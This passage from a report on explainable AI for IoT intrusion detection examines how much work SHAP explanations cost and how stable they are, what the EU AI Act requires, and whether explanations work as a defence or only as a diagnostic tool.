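Tolay tried several rules for choosing which flows to explain. Explaining only the alarms saved about half the work when half the flows were attacks, but it left every missed attack unexplained because the detector had classified those flows as harmless. Explaining only uncertain classifications, with an attack probability between 40 and 60 per cent, saved more than 99.5 per cent of the work but skipped almost all the attacks.

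The preferred rule is to explain every alarm, plus any other flow whose attack probability is above a low threshold. Tolay set the threshold on separate data to include about 95 per cent of missed attacks. For XGBoost, the threshold was 0.65 per cent. When half the flows were malicious, the rule saved 15 per cent of the explanation work for the decision tree and 23 per cent for each of the other two models. Lowering the target to 90 per cent raised the savings to between 28 and 32 per cent. On the original test set, where nearly every flow was an attack, the savings at the 95 per cent target were under 3 per cent.

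Most real networks have far fewer attacks than either test set. Tolay's figures imply that the rule would explain about 53 per cent of harmless flows for XGBoost and 55 per cent for the random forest. The next table applies those rates to the earlier example of a network with a million flows a day, 100 of them malicious. It assumes the models behave the same way there and the computer is as fast as Tolay's.

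| What the system explains | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 4,700 flows, 1.4 seconds | 2,400 flows, 5.5 minutes |
| Alarms and flows above the threshold | 532,000 flows, 2.6 minutes | 550,000 flows, 21 hours |
| Every flow | 1,000,000 flows, 4.9 minutes | 1,000,000 flows, 39 hours |

Explaining only the alarms is feasible with either model, even on a gateway ten times slower than this computer. Explaining every flow is feasible on this computer with XGBoost but not with the random forest, which would need 39 hours for each day's traffic. An attacker who can trigger floods of false alarms could also overload the explainer. With the random forest, it produces about seven explanations a second, while the uncontrolled flood in the earlier example produced 400 alarms a second.

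The middle row also shows the limits of explaining missed attacks. XGBoost would miss about three of the 100 attacks. The rule would probably explain all three, but it would also explain 532,000 other flows, too many for any analyst to read. The explanations would help only if another program examined them, as the fingerprint detector does, and that program would raise its own false alarms.

### Stable explanations and misleading importance

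To measure stability, Tolay took 100 flows, half of them attacks, and made small random changes to up to nine traffic statistics. Tolay kept only the changes that left the detector's answer the same and moved its confidence by no more than five percentage points. For XGBoost, the typical overlap between the top five features before and after the change was 0.67, meaning one of the five had been replaced. An analyst who saw two nearly identical flows might get slightly different reasons for the same answer. Doubling the size of the changes reduced the average overlap for all three models, to between 0.75 and 0.86.

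The sizes of the SHAP values shifted more for attacks than for harmless flows in every model. For the decision tree, the average shift was about six times as large. Attacks are also the flows that analysts most need to understand. But Tolay's changes were random and could produce unrealistic traffic, so the test doesn't show how SHAP would respond to an attacker trying to change the explanation.

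Another test shows that importance scores can mislead. XGBoost's built-in scores, which are separate from SHAP, put most of the weight on a feature called Number, whose median was 10 for harmless flows and 100 for attacks. When Tolay removed Number and retrained the model, the F1 score fell by only 0.00002, so the high importance score did not mean that the detector needed the feature.

That result doesn't rule out the possibility that the detector relies on a shortcut. The round medians of 10 and 100 may reflect how the dataset's creators grouped packets, and other features, such as the total size of the packets, could carry the same information. If so, removing Number would leave the shortcut in place. Tolay says the evidence neither proves nor disproves such a leak.

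### Do explanations improve analysts' decisions?

There is almost no direct evidence that explanations help the people who use them. None of the studies that Ogunseyi and colleagues reviewed tested explanations with analysts. Tolay's study had no human participants either, and Tolay says the results don't show that explanations improve trust, decisions or responses. The expert evaluation in Varol and Karakaya's review concerned usefulness. *Explainable AI in IoT* cites work that links explanations to less alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many alarms. It also cites a warning that oversimplified explanations may mislead people.

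It is easier to ask experts whether an explanation is useful than to measure whether it helps, and the two results may differ. Suppose explanations make analysts more willing to believe the detector, whether it is right or wrong. In the earlier example with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, there were 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day. If analysts accepted an extra 10 per cent of each, they would stop nine more attacks but block about 1,000 more harmless flows, and they might still rate the explanations as very useful.

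A good explanation could instead help analysts reject false alarms, just as the explanation in Wei and colleagues' case study might have helped them recognise a real scan. Both effects are plausible, and the existing studies can't show which is larger.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Some companies may have to explain their systems even if doing so doesn't make the systems safer. *Explainable AI in IoT* reports that the EU AI Act requires high-risk IoT applications, such as medical devices and critical infrastructure, to provide auditable explanations. The Act itself, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires less than that.

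Article 13, on transparency, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity shown in testing. The article doesn't require SHAP, LIME or a separate explanation for every alarm.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must protect these systems against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name explanations among these measures, so a developer can't assume that adding SHAP to a detector will meet the requirement.

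Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover systems that are high-risk because they help to run critical infrastructure, such as a water or electricity supply.

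An ordinary IDS will often fall outside all three articles. The Act treats AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk when it is a safety component, and its recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity. A model that controls pressure in a water main could therefore be high-risk, while a model used only to detect intruders on the same network might not be.

The EU has postponed most high-risk duties, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and the second to AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own EU safety rules. Articles 13 and 15 follow these dates. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which has applied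 since 2 August 2026, but it covers only systems that count as high-risk under Annex III, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

### An immature defence or a misused diagnostic tool?

The gaps in the coverage table may exist because explanation-based defences are new and researchers have not yet run the harder tests. On this reading, some of the defences will pass those tests. Reported error rates are low for both attribution fingerprinting and the SHAP-based credibility check, and Tolay's figures for XGBoost suggest that explaining every flow need not take too much computation.

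Alternatively, explanation may be a diagnostic tool that researchers have wrongly expected to work as a defence. Ogunseyi and colleagues found no study in which adding SHAP or LIME made a detector less accurate. They regard this as good news, but explanations calculated after a decision can't make that decision more accurate either.

There is also a mathematical argument for this view. For a fixed detector and background sample, exact SHAP values φ(X) depend only on the input X. If Y records whether the flow is an attack, then

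I(Y; φ(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The SHAP values can't contain any information about the attack that was not already in the flow. A second detector that reads them could, in principle, do equally well with the original 39 features.

The inequality is weaker than it looks, because information can be present but hard for a small model to use. SHAP values might bring out a pattern that is hard for an autoencoder to learn from raw traffic, just as a flow's packet rate is easier to use than a list of arrival times. The fingerprinting experiment did not settle whether this happens.

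For now, the diagnostic reading fits more of the evidence. It explains why the table has no entries for model extraction and inference attacks, where explanations give attackers extra information, and why a factory password or an injected instruction needs a different remedy. The view that explainable defences are immature remains plausible for evasion, where they have achieved low error rates but nobody seems to have tested them against an attacker who knew about the explanations.

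A wrong explanation also does less harm in diagnosis than in a defence that acts on explanations automatically. When SHAP suggested that a detector relied on the TCP checksum, a developer could check this by removing that feature, and would lose only a little time if SHAP was wrong. When an automatic defence acts on a wrong explanation, it may let an attack through or cut off a compressor. An automatic defence also has to keep up with the traffic, while diagnosis can wait until the next day and run on a larger computer.
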